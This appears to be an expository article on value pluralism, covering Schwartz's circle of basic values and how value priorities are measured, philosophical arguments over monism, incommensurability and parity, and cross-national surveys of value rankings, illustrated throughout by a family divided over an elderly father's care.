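# Value pluralism: how people rank values differently, and whose values a system should serve

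## Values, value priorities and virtues: the terms and the measuring scheme

Value pluralism is the view that many different things are worth caring about and that they do not all derive from a single good. People also use the term more loosely to mean that individuals rank values differently. Most people want safety, freedom, some success and a decent life for others, and they can often have some of each. When they cannot, they have to put one ahead of another, and they differ in which they choose.

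Suppose an ageing father lives alone and wants to stay in his own home. His daughter and son agree that he would be safer and healthier in residential care, because the stairs are steep and he forgets his tablets. The daughter wants him to move, though she would hate to see anyone order him about. The son thinks he should stay, though he worries about his father's safety. Both value autonomy (a person's control over his own life) and well-being, but the daughter puts well-being first and the son puts autonomy first, so more information about the risks won't settle their disagreement.

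Real families usually disagree about facts too, such as how likely a fall is, or whether a man would be healthier if he had to leave the street he knows. Even if this family agreed on all those facts, its members would still rank the values differently.

### What the terms mean

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, devised the classification of values that psychologists now use most. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Security and independence fit this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not. The son's opinion that his father should stay at home is an attitude rather than a value, because it concerns one particular question. He would also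 apply the value behind it in arguments about schools, jobs and marriages.

A value priority is the importance of a value to a person relative to that person's other values. Priorities usually influence decisions without people noticing. According to Schwartz (2022), people rarely think about their values in everyday decisions, and notice them only when an action would serve one value they cherish and harm another. People can pursue competing values at different times and in different settings, though not in a single act. The daughter can let her father manage his own money and nag him about his tablets in the same week, but her decision about whether he stays or goes cannot serve both values.

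A virtue is a settled disposition to feel, judge and act well in some respect, such as honesty or courage. Virtues are easy to confuse with values because the same word often names both. Schwartz's questionnaires include "honest", "forgiving" and "loyal" among the goals that people rate, but someone who rates honesty highly has only reported that she cares about it, and she may not tell the truth. Schwartz makes a similar distinction between values and personality traits in *Basic Human Values*, where he notes that people who value creativity are not necessarily creative, and people who conform do not necessarily value conformity. The son and the daughter may both be kind, but their priorities could still affect what each of them thinks kindness requires.

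"Value pluralism" has at least three uses, and arguments go wrong when people confuse them. Moral value pluralism is the philosophical claim that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one another or to some master value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts it with monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value, and notes that pluralism does not entail relativism. A pluralist can hold that some ways of ordering values are mistaken.

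Value disagreement is the observed fact that people and groups rank values differently. It neither proves moral pluralism nor depends on it. Even if only happiness mattered in the end, the son and daughter could rank independence and safety differently because they disagreed about what keeps an old man happy. And everyone might happen to rank values the same way even if there were many basic values.

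Political pluralism concerns how far a government may restrict people's freedom to live by their own values. An example is whether a public authority may move the father against his will. Some liberals, including Isaiah Berlin, base political pluralism on the claim that values cannot all be reduced to a single one, but people can defend toleration on other grounds.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz derived ten broad values from three problems that every human group has to solve: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating with one another, and ensuring the group's survival. To cope with these problems, people need goals they can name and talk about. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need for people to get along and for groups to last, since both fail if nobody restrains impulses that hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the demands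 for independence that arise in dealing with others.

| Value | The goal | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action: choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
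| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
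| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Some of these values are similar. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to customs handed down from the past. Benevolence and conformity can lead to the same action. A daughter who visits her father because she wants him to be well acts on benevolence, but if she visits because she dreads what the neighbours would think, she acts on conformity.

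The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can often serve both. A person who seeks success usually gains standing as well, for example, which makes achievement and power neighbours. Values far apart on the circle tend to conflict. Seeking novelty undermines custom, and putting one's own success first gets in the way of helping people who need one's time. The four larger groups therefore form two opposing pairs. Openness to change, which favours independent thought and new experience, opposes conservation, which favours order, restraint and custom. Self-enhancement, which puts one's own success and status first, opposes self-transcendence, which puts the welfare of others first.

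The circle predicts how values relate to behaviour fairly well. A behaviour that goes with one value should also go with its neighbours, but the link should weaken further round the circle and reverse on the far side. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) reports that people who rate stimulation highly are readier to take up innovations such as the internet, as are those who rate its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, highly. People who favour conformity, tradition or security are less ready. The proposal draws on 210 samples, mostly of schoolteachers or students, with 64,271 people from 67 countries. Researchers in 18 countries also added locally important values that they thought Schwartz might have missed. These correlated with the existing ten as expected and gave no evidence of a new one.

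That strongly supports the general shape, but the details are less firm. Schwartz has always described the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the borders between the ten values are partly a matter of convenience. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that the original questionnaire separated all ten values in only 30% of the samples examined, compared with 79% for the shorter version in the European Social Survey, an academic survey run every two years since 2002. The European samples were also larger and came from richer countries, both of which help to separate the values. The distances around the circle are not necessarily equal either, so two values directly opposite each other on the diagram may not be the pair most strongly in conflict.

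### Nineteen values, and where autonomy and well-being fit

Because the borders between values are movable, researchers can divide the circle more finely. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19 values. The paper splits self-direction into thought and action, power into dominance over people and control of resources, and security into personal and societal. It splits conformity into following rules and not upsetting others, benevolence into caring and dependability, and universalism into concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition stay whole. The paper also adds face (keeping one's public image and avoiding humiliation) and humility (recognising one's insignificance in the wider world), which lie on the borders between other values.

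They tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two-thirds of them university students, and could statistically distinguish all 19 values. Measuring values more finely can change a conclusion. A single score for "security" would have hidden the result of an earlier study of Italy, Spain and Germany, in which people who valued the security of society were more likely to see immigration as harmful, but the value people placed on their personal safety did not predict this view.

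Autonomy is fairly easy to place in this scheme. Schwartz and Sortheix (2018), in *Values and Subjective Well-Being*, pair it with self-direction, and the father's wish matches self-direction in action, the freedom to determine what one does. Schwartz and colleagues expect that value to conflict most with conformity to rules. A care home's fixed mealtimes are one example of such a rule.

Well-being has no single place in the scheme. The father's physical safety belongs under personal security and his pleasures under hedonism, while his children's concern for his welfare is benevolence. Health doesn't fit well anywhere. In 45% of 255 samples, the questionnaire's item on health fell far from the other security items, and Schwartz and colleagues suspect that health is a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures. Psychologists use "subjective well-being" to mean how happy and satisfied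 people are with their lives, which Schwartz and Sortheix treat as a result that a person's values may raise or lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that "well-being" may also be shorthand for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement.

The circle suggests that the family's quarrel is better described as self-direction against security than as autonomy against well-being. Benevolence is not the opposite of self-direction. Among Germans in the 2012 European Social Survey, GESIS, a German social-science institute, found a correlation of 0.61 between benevolence and self-direction, but only 0.08 between self-direction and security. (A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The weight the daughter gives to safety, rather than her love for her father, probably sets her against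 his independence.

### How to measure a priority

In the European Social Survey, interviewers describe 21 people in portraits of a sentence or two, and respondents say how much each person is like them. One portrait describes a person who likes to be free and make his own decisions, and another describes someone who avoids anything that might endanger his safety. Each value has two portraits, except universalism, which has three. Researchers code the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), with 5 meaning "like me".

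These raw ratings are a poor guide to priorities, because people use the scale differently. Some say that nearly everything is like them, some stay around the middle, and others give high marks to only a few portraits. Schwartz therefore recommends a correction, and GESIS gives it in its simplest form:

**priority of a value = the person's average rating for that value − the person's average rating over all 21 portraits**

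A positive result means the value matters more to the person than their values do on average, and a negative result means it matters less. Suppose the father's children take the survey. The daughter tends to give high marks, and her 21 answers add up to 112, an average of 5.33. The son's add up to 84, an average of 4.

| | Daughter: rating | Daughter: priority | Son: rating | Son: priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
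| Self-direction | 5 | −0.33 | 5 | +1.00 |
| Security | 6 | +0.67 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | 6 | +0.67 | 5 | +1.00 |

Both children gave self-direction a 5, which makes it one of the son's highest priorities but is below the daughter's average rating. Comparing their raw ratings of benevolence would also be misleading, because she rated it higher than he did, but it is further above his other values than it is above hers.

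The correction makes a real difference to findings. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) cites figures from a review of 60 studies on values and personality, where the correlation between valuing power and being agreeable is −0.25 in raw ratings and −0.57 in corrected ones. Part of the gap arises because each person's priorities, summed over all the portraits, always equal zero, so a higher score on one value requires a lower score elsewhere.

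Schwartz gives several reasons for not asking people to rank their values. Ranking forces people to separate values that matter equally to them, and to compare values that they may experience as incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. It also leaves no room for goals that a person rejects outright. And people seldom weigh their values so precisely in life; they attend to one and keep the others loosely in mind. These reasons are reasonable, but Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues (2015) identified a drawback of avoiding rankings. Relative importance is central to the theory, but the instruments that researchers used to validate the theory never measured relative importance directly, so researchers have to infer people's priorities from separate ratings.

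Borg and Bardi raise a different worry, about the average that the formula subtracts. That average, which researchers usually treat as a habit of answering, might also reflect how much values guide a person overall. If so, subtracting it loses real information. The son's average of 4 could mean that he gives high marks sparingly, or that principles of every kind guide him less than they guide his sister, and nobody can tell which from the corrected score. The corrected score is still better for comparing what two people put first, but the raw ratings may be better for studying, say, whether people with strong values of any sort find more meaning in life.

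The father's case also shows a limit that no correction removes, because respondents describe what matters in their own lives. A daughter may say that she is very much like a person who makes her own decisions, but her answer doesn't show whether she would allow the same freedom to a father who forgets his tablets.

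## Philosophical arguments over whether values are many and can be ranked

Schwartz's circle describes what people care about, but not whether its ten values are fundamentally separate, as pluralists believe, or matter only because they lead to a single good such as happiness, as monists believe. Monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy, but the philosopher Blum lists only five recent authors who defend it.

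Monists and pluralists can agree that people face more than one value when they choose. Someone deciding whether to spend a free year painting or studying weighs beauty against knowledge, and hardly anyone denies that these are different things to care about. A hedonist, who believes that only pleasure is good in itself, can accept that both are values but add that they matter because of the pleasure they bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this non-foundational pluralism, with many values at the level of choice and one at the foundation. Foundational pluralists think there are several values at the foundation too.

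### Moore, Ross and Mill

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that many different things are good but that they all share one property, goodness. He thought nobody could define this property, because whatever definition someone offers, such as "pleasant", one can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good. In his view, things have different amounts of goodness, and we compare two goods by comparing those amounts. Judith Jarvis Thomson found this absurd. She argued that a good fountain pen and a good logic book have no goodness in common, because a thing can only be good in some particular way.

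Moore was a pluralist about what makes things good, but a monist about goodness itself. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, imagines asking a hedonist to list everything that is good in itself and to explain each entry. The hedonist would always explain that the thing is pleasure or contains pleasure. Moore would need several explanations, because he would list some things as instances of beauty and others as instances of pleasure. Tucker calls this weak pluralism. But Moore believed in only one kind of goodness, while strong pluralists think there are several, so that wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways and no common scale measures both.

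In *The Right and the Good*, the Oxford philosopher Ross (1930) attacked another part of Moore's theory, the principle that an act is right when it produces more good than any alternative. Ross listed seven kinds of duty: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself, and not harming people. He called them prima facie duties, meaning each would settle what to do if no other duty applied.

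A woman who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should obviously stop if she could help the victims of an accident on the way. On Moore's principle, she should stop because helping produces more good. Ross thought instead that she has two duties and that relieving distress is the more pressing one here. He then considered a case where keeping a promise and helping someone else would produce equal amounts of good. If Moore were right, it wouldn't matter which she did, but Ross was sure that she should keep her promise. A follower of Moore might reply that broken promises weaken trust, but the equal totals already include that harm. The follower therefore has to reject Ross's judgement about the case, which many people would find hard to do.

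Ross was a pluralist mainly about duties. He also thought that some things, chiefly virtue, knowledge and pleasure, are good in themselves, and that these share a property that makes them good.

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, can be read as either a pluralist or a monist. He held that pleasures of the intellect are higher than pleasures of the body, and that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both would prefer. If these judges merely detect which pleasure is better, there are at least two kinds of value and Mill is a pluralist. But if their preference makes it better, only one thing gives a pleasure its value, and he is a monist.

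### Regret after a right choice

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued for pluralism from the ordinary experience of choosing rightly and still having good reason to regret what was given up. One of Williams's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he thought that a rational person must regard a conflict of beliefs as one that can eventually disappear, but need not think the same of an ethical conflict. Someone who discovers that one of her beliefs is false can drop it without loss, but losing out in a choice doesn't show that a value is false.

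A contributor to BEARS, an online review of moral and political philosophy, reconstructs Stocker's version of the argument. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who rightly chooses the greater of two goods can reasonably regret the lesser.
2. This regret is reasonable only if the lesser good had something that the greater good lacks.
3. If the two were just different amounts of the same good, the greater would lack nothing that the lesser had.
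4. So the two goods are of different kinds.

Someone who takes the better of two jobs may still regret not living in the town where the other job was, whereas someone who takes £10 when she could have had £5 has nothing to regret.

Hurka (1996) denied the third step, although he believes there are several goods. Suppose a person can give ten units of pleasure to Ann or five to Ben. Giving the ten to Ann is better, but Ben's five are not part of Ann's ten, so it makes sense to regret that Ben went without, even if pleasure is the only good. Hurka made the same point about pleasures at different times, and about pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. He thought it fitting to want each good in proportion to how good it is, so it is also fitting to feel some regret at losing the lesser one.

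Stocker (1996) replied that Hurka had relied on pluralism without noticing. Stocker couldn't see how anyone could regret watching the film *Fargo* at one cinema rather than another if the pleasure was exactly the same. Stocker thought people regret Ben's loss because Ben matters separately from Ann, and that anyone who cares about who gets the pleasure, as well as how much there is, already recognises more than one value. Hurka answered that this begged the question, because the number of values in a theory depends on how it explains why good things are good, and this theory's explanation is always pleasure. Hooker (1996) thought Hurka had conclusively refuted the argument from regret to pluralism.

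The argument does fail as a proof, since a person can regret a loss without believing in a second kind of good, but monists still have to explain some cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on pluralism notes, someone who thinks that only the total of pleasure matters can feel sorry for Ben but cannot think that anything of moral importance is missing. The woman who stopped at the accident would normally owe her friend an apology, which is hard to explain if her only duty was to do the most good. Pluralists face an objection too. In *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated.

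David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument from weakness of will. They thought only a pluralist could explain why people choose what they know to be worse, since nobody would knowingly take less of the same thing. Even Stocker rejects this. A hedonist may know that one evening will be more pleasant and still feel drawn to the other because it is more unusual.

### Goods that no quantity can outweigh

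Mill's idea of higher pleasures suggests another argument for pluralism. If it is better to be an unhappy human being than a happy pig, perhaps no amount of a pig's pleasure can outweigh what the human being has. Philosophers call this a discontinuity. If reading a great novel is worth 100 units and eating a doughnut is worth 1, then 101 doughnuts outweigh the novel. Whatever the figures, some number of doughnuts will always be enough if each one adds the same amount. Pluralists conclude that if no number is enough, the two pleasures are not on the same scale.

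Monists reply that each additional doughnut adds less value. If the first is worth 1 unit, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, no number of doughnuts is worth more than 2 units in total. A novel worth more than that is therefore better than any number of doughnuts, even if there is only one kind of value. But the decline has to be steep enough. If the second is worth a half, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, and enough doughnuts are eventually worth more than the novel.

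James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, didn't think that boredom explained every case. Someone who understands two goods may want a certain amount of one more than any amount of the other, even if the other never becomes boring. Griffin explained such rankings by what people desire when they are well informed. He accepted that this account was compatible with a strong form of pluralism, although it looks monist because a single thing, informed desire, gives everything its value. He had to restrict the theory to informed desires because people sometimes want things that are bad for them, and the restriction shifts attention to the features of what people want, such as whether it is a real accomplishment.

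The discontinuity argument also depends on judgements about unlimited quantities, which nobody has experienced, so it is probably weaker evidence than the everyday cases of regret and broken promises.

Monists also argue from simplicity. They say that a bare list of values doesn't explain what makes the items on it valuable, whereas saying that they all contribute to well-being does. Patricia Marino answers that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if it is false. Ross had made a similar point about his own untidy list of duties, writing that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic".

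### Two careers and a pay rise

Many people object to pluralism because they assume that nobody could choose rationally between values that have nothing in common. Values are incommensurable if they share no common measure, while options are incomparable if no comparison holds between them, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that options can be comparable even when the values are incommensurable. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more. Tucker disagrees and treats incommensurability and incomparability as inseparable.

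Harder cases arise when neither option is clearly ahead. Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law would give her financial security and philosophy would give her intellectual excitement, and after long thought neither seems the better career for her. One might guess that the two are equally good. Philosophers test that guess with the small-improvement argument:

1. Neither law nor philosophy is the better career for her.
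2. Law with a small pay rise is better than law without it.
3. Law with the pay rise is still not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy. Law with the pay rise is better than law but not better than philosophy, so the two careers are not equally good.
5. So law is neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good.

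One career might be better even if the graduate can't tell which. Chang responds to this objection with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so more information wouldn't help her rank them.

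Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, concluded that two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang objects that people seem to choose between careers for good reasons, and she thinks they could not if the careers were incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, in which two options are "on a par". Options on a par differ in value, unlike equally good ones, but the difference favours neither. According to Chang, this can happen when options are very different in quality but roughly as good as each other overall. For example, an original but poorly developed essay and a thorough but dull one may both deserve a B, though neither is better and they are hardly equal.

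| How the options compare | What Chang thinks one should do |
|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it |
| They are equally good | Pick either, for instance by tossing a coin |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| They are incomparable | Plump for one, without guidance from reason |

Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. Law with the pay rise is on a par with philosophy, and philosophy is on a par with law at the old salary, but law with the pay rise is better than law at the old salary.

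### Are hard comparisons only vague?

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, offers a rival explanation that needs no fourth relation. Some colours are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some are definitely not, and some are borderline cases. Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way. Law is better on some precise meanings of "better career" and philosophy is better on others, so it is indeterminate which is better. Neither career is definitely better, but he would not accept the first step of the small-improvement argument, that neither is better, as definitely true. The pay rise makes law better on more of these precise meanings, but not on all of them.

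To support his view, Broome adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. One day the student turns down a fairly safe passage and stays. The next day only a dangerous passage is available, and he takes it. Each choice seems permissible, but he ends up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safe one. If the options are on a par, he may have done nothing wrong. Broome finds this unsatisfactory. He argues that however we make "better" precise, either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage. The student has therefore definitely made a mistake, even if it is indeterminate on which day.

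Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, rejects the view that hard cases of comparison are cases of vagueness. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, people can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald. But someone who arbitrarily declares investment banking a better career than interior design has not settled how the careers compare. Chang argues that the same is true when a teacher has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, so the importance of the choice doesn't explain the difference. She also thinks the vagueness view imposes a feature on hard cases that they do not and should not have.

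Broome has given up one of his original arguments. He used to hold that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is unclear whether Y is better than X, then Y must be better. Luke Elson, a philosopher at the University of Reading, found a counterexample. Elson prefers holidaying in large countries. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, so by Broome's principle France is definitely better than Ireland, which makes France definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way makes France definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome accepts the counterexample but thinks the principle may hold in more ordinary cases. Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

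Chang's objection about declaring a winner seems to be the most serious difficulty for the vagueness view, and the student's two choices seem to be the most serious for parity. Neither view, if correct, would prove that values are many. Tucker considers whether a monist could also face vague comparisons, if the single property of goodness didn't always come in definite amounts. He rejects the idea because he finds such vagueness unintelligible, but acknowledges that other philosophers accept it.

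### Choosing without a common scale

Williams thought it was a mistake to demand a common scale for values. People weigh the beauty of a building against its cost without treating beauty as a kind of money, or treating both as examples of some third thing. He called the assumption that such comparisons need a common consideration "at once very powerful and utterly baseless".

Many pluralists explain such choices by practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the good judgement that people acquire through experience. Ross similarly thought that a person whose duties conflict should study the situation until she forms a "considered opinion" about which duty is more pressing, and that she can never have more than an opinion. He added that Moore was no better off, because anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must also rely on an opinion about which is the greater good.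 But an appeal to judgement explains little, and it gives two sensible people who judge differently no way to find out who is right. And if the wise person is detecting which option contains more goodness, then there is a single underlying value, as monists claim.

Stocker and Chang suggest comparing options under a broader value. People can often say easily whether lying on a beach or discussing philosophy would make for a more pleasing day, even though the two may seem impossible to compare. Chang calls the broader value a covering value, and "goodness as a career" is another example. A covering value gives people something definite to argue about, but somebody still has to explain how much each part counts. People settled the proportions of gin and vermouth in a martini by agreeing on what to call a martini, but nobody can settle the proportions of security and excitement in a good career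 that way. If the covering value were the only thing that mattered, monism would be true. Chang replies that a covering value has enough unity to support comparisons while its parts remain separate values.

Raz argued instead that reasons often only make several options eligible, and the person then chooses among them. This is plausible for a choice between a banana and a pear, but much harder to accept for a serious moral choice, because people expect to be able to defend such choices to others. Chang argues that when two careers are on a par, a person can commit herself to the financial security of law, and that commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. She can also drift into law without such a commitment, because it is the easiest path or will please her parents. On this view, two people in the same position can commit to different careers, and each can then have most reason to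 follow the one she committed to. But Broome points out that commitments don't remove every hard choice, since the values people create for themselves may also conflict.

If some goods have no common measure, nobody can produce the greatest total of them, so Tucker concludes that strong pluralism also rules out nearly every theory on which people ought to maximise the good. He thinks weak pluralism avoids this problem and still allows for many different sources of value.

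### From colliding goods to liberalism

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, made pluralism a political issue. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), he begins by observing that if people agreed about the ends of life, only technical questions about means would remain. He believed they never would, because great goods such as liberty and equality conflict. For example, parents' freedom to buy a better education for their children conflicts with equal opportunity for all children.

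Conflicts between values don't by themselves refute monism, because, as the political theorist Crowder explains, a monist can accept that values conflict and still believe that a single correct formula resolves every conflict. Berlin denied that there is such a formula. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) discuss a stronger kind of conflict, in which advancing one value means losing some of another, and the two have no common measure or ranking.

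Berlin thought that if people have to choose between ultimate goods, and reason doesn't dictate one answer, the freedom to make that choice matters a great deal. William Galston, an American political theorist, similarly argues that people should be presumed free, within limits, to live by their own ordering of values. A government that imposes one ordering on everybody would need to show that the ordering is right, which it usually cannot do if pluralism is true.

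In an interview with Ambrosi (2007), *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*, Crowder set out the objection that liberals also rank values. They generally put individual liberty and toleration above other values, but if pluralism is true, there seems to be no general ranking that places liberty before equality, order or community. Galston's own definition sharpens the problem because, as Tucker reports, he counts a theory as pluralist only if it neither reduces goods to a single measure nor arranges them in a complete hierarchy. A liberal who put liberty first in every conflict would at least be moving towards such a hierarchy.

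Berlin thought that when ultimate values conflict, people can decide in the light of general ideals and the whole pattern of life of their group or society. Liberty might then deserve priority in a society that has long lived by it. But this argument gives people elsewhere no reason to adopt liberalism, and Tucker objects that such standards are only the ones people happen to have. Some theorists argue that pluralism favours communities and their traditions over liberal government. Crowder, in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, accepts that community is an important value but thinks that pluralists must also be ready to question traditions, and that pluralism therefore points towards personal autonomy. People who face conflicting goods without a formula for choosing between them need to be able to judge for themselves.

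Crowder's argument is better than a bare appeal to liberty, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person can reasonably value a settled way of life above independent judgement. Pluralism is a good reason to distrust officials who claim to know the one correct ranking of values, but it doesn't follow that liberty should take priority whenever it conflicts with something else.

### Pluralism, relativism and disagreement

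Pluralists need not accept the relativist's view that any ranking is as good as any other. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, argues that pluralists differ from relativists because they place rational limits on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can deny that cruelty is a value at all. She can also think that a man who lets a friend drown to keep his shoes dry has made a mistake, even though comfort and friendship have no common unit. Hard cases like the two careers arise only when neither option is clearly better.

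Disagreement about rankings doesn't prove pluralism, since it may come from ignorance or irrationality. The feeling that moral life contains many values doesn't prove it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cites empirical work by Michael Gill and Shaun Nichols that supports this impression, but monists accept the impression and try to explain it, for instance by the many different things that produce pleasure. Pluralism can change how people regard their opponents. John Kekes, a pluralist, argues that when a disagreement resists every attempt to resolve it, the cause may be the variety of values rather than the other person's wickedness.

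## Surveys of how people, parties and nations rank values

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that people in most countries, on average, rank Schwartz's ten values in nearly the same order. They were looking for similarities between nations, whereas psychologists had long looked almost entirely for differences.

### A common order

Schwartz and Bardi used Schwartz's original questionnaire, which is longer and more abstract than the portraits in the European Social Survey. It lists 56 or 57 single values, such as "creativity" and "social order", each with a short explanation. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not important), or −1 if it is opposed to their principles. Most of the scale is positive because most people think most values are desirable. Schwartz and Bardi combined the 45 items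 that have nearly the same meaning across cultures into scores for the ten values. They also shifted each sample's scores to centre on 4, because people in some samples rate everything higher.

The samples came from 63 nations and formed three sets. One covered adults in 13 nations, another about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56, and the third about 19,000 college students in 54. The analysis relied most on the adult samples, which came closest to representing whole populations, though some were narrow. China's consisted of Shanghai factory workers, South Africa's of white employees in Midrand, and the Netherlands' of employed men.

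| Value | Adults (13 nations) | Teachers (56 nations) | Students (54 nations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
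| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence came first in all three sets and power came last. Self-direction and universalism were always in the top three. The order in the middle is less certain, and among the adults the gaps between self-direction, universalism and security were too small to rank them reliably.

To see how closely individual countries follow the average order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ten scores with the average scores of the other samples in its set. The correlation was at least 0.80 for 83% of the samples. Among the adult samples, it ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 for the white South Africans. The choice of items doesn't seem to explain the agreement. When they randomly split the items for each value into two halves 20 times, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average.

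The main exception was black Africa. In every black African sample, the average teacher or student rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The African samples agreed closely with one another, so they probably share a different order rather than having answered at random. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this is because people who live closely together in large households need rules and obedience more than independent minds. These Africans grew up in households that averaged more than ten members, often from several generations. The results should be read with some caution because in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers didn't distinguish several of the ten values from one another.

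Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order by what societies need from their members. Families and other close groups fail without mutual help, so adults teach benevolence early and often. Self-direction helps people solve new problems and rarely harms others, whereas people who seek power often harm or exploit others. Societies also must allow some ambition and pleasure, because members who got nothing for themselves would stop contributing. Schwartz and Bardi call this explanation tentative. It is plausible, but such explanations are easy to construct after seeing the ranking.

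### Singapore and the United States against the baseline

Nearly every country puts benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, so finding this pattern in one country is hardly informative. Schwartz and Bardi argue that a group's ratings make sense only in comparison with the common baseline. Their two examples are 149 teachers in Singapore and students from five American universities. In the table, a positive difference means that the group rated the value higher than the worldwide average for teachers or students.

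| Value | Singapore teachers: rank | Difference from teachers' baseline | US students: rank | Difference from students' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2 | −0.01 | 1 | +0.11 |
| Self-direction | 5 | −0.48 | 4 | −0.21 |
| Universalism | 4 | −0.16 | 7 | −0.48 |
| Security | 1 | +0.46 | 6 | −0.13 |
| Conformity | 3 | +0.39 | 5 | +0.20 |
| Achievement | 6 | −0.25 | 2 | +0.52 |
| Hedonism | 8 | −0.50 | 3 | +0.70 |
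| Stimulation | 9 | −0.14 | 8 | +0.10 |
| Tradition | 7 | +0.56 | 9 | +0.14 |
| Power | 10 | +0.09 | 10 | +0.28 |

Someone who saw only the Singaporean ranks would conclude that tradition matters little to these teachers, because it comes seventh. In fact it is the value they rate furthest above the baseline. They also seem fairly friendly to independent thought, which comes fifth, but teachers elsewhere value it much more. The American students put power last, as nearly everyone does, yet they care about it more than students in most countries. Their top rating for benevolence is ordinary. What stands out is the low rating for universalism, which is 1.7 standard deviations below the baseline. (A standard deviation here is the typical distance between one country's average and the average of all the countries.)

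Schwartz and Bardi link the American results to the country's individualism and its weak tradition of welfare socialism, but students at five universities are limited evidence for such a broad claim. American teachers' scores correlated more closely with their own baseline (0.95) than the students' scores did with theirs (0.89), so some of the apparently American pattern may be specific to young people at college.

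A correlation of 0.89 is compatible with large disagreements. The Singaporean teachers also had a correlation of 0.89 with their baseline, although they differed greatly from it on several values. Two groups that both rank benevolence far above power can have a high correlation and still differ over security and freedom, the values that divided the old man's children.

### More variation within countries than between them

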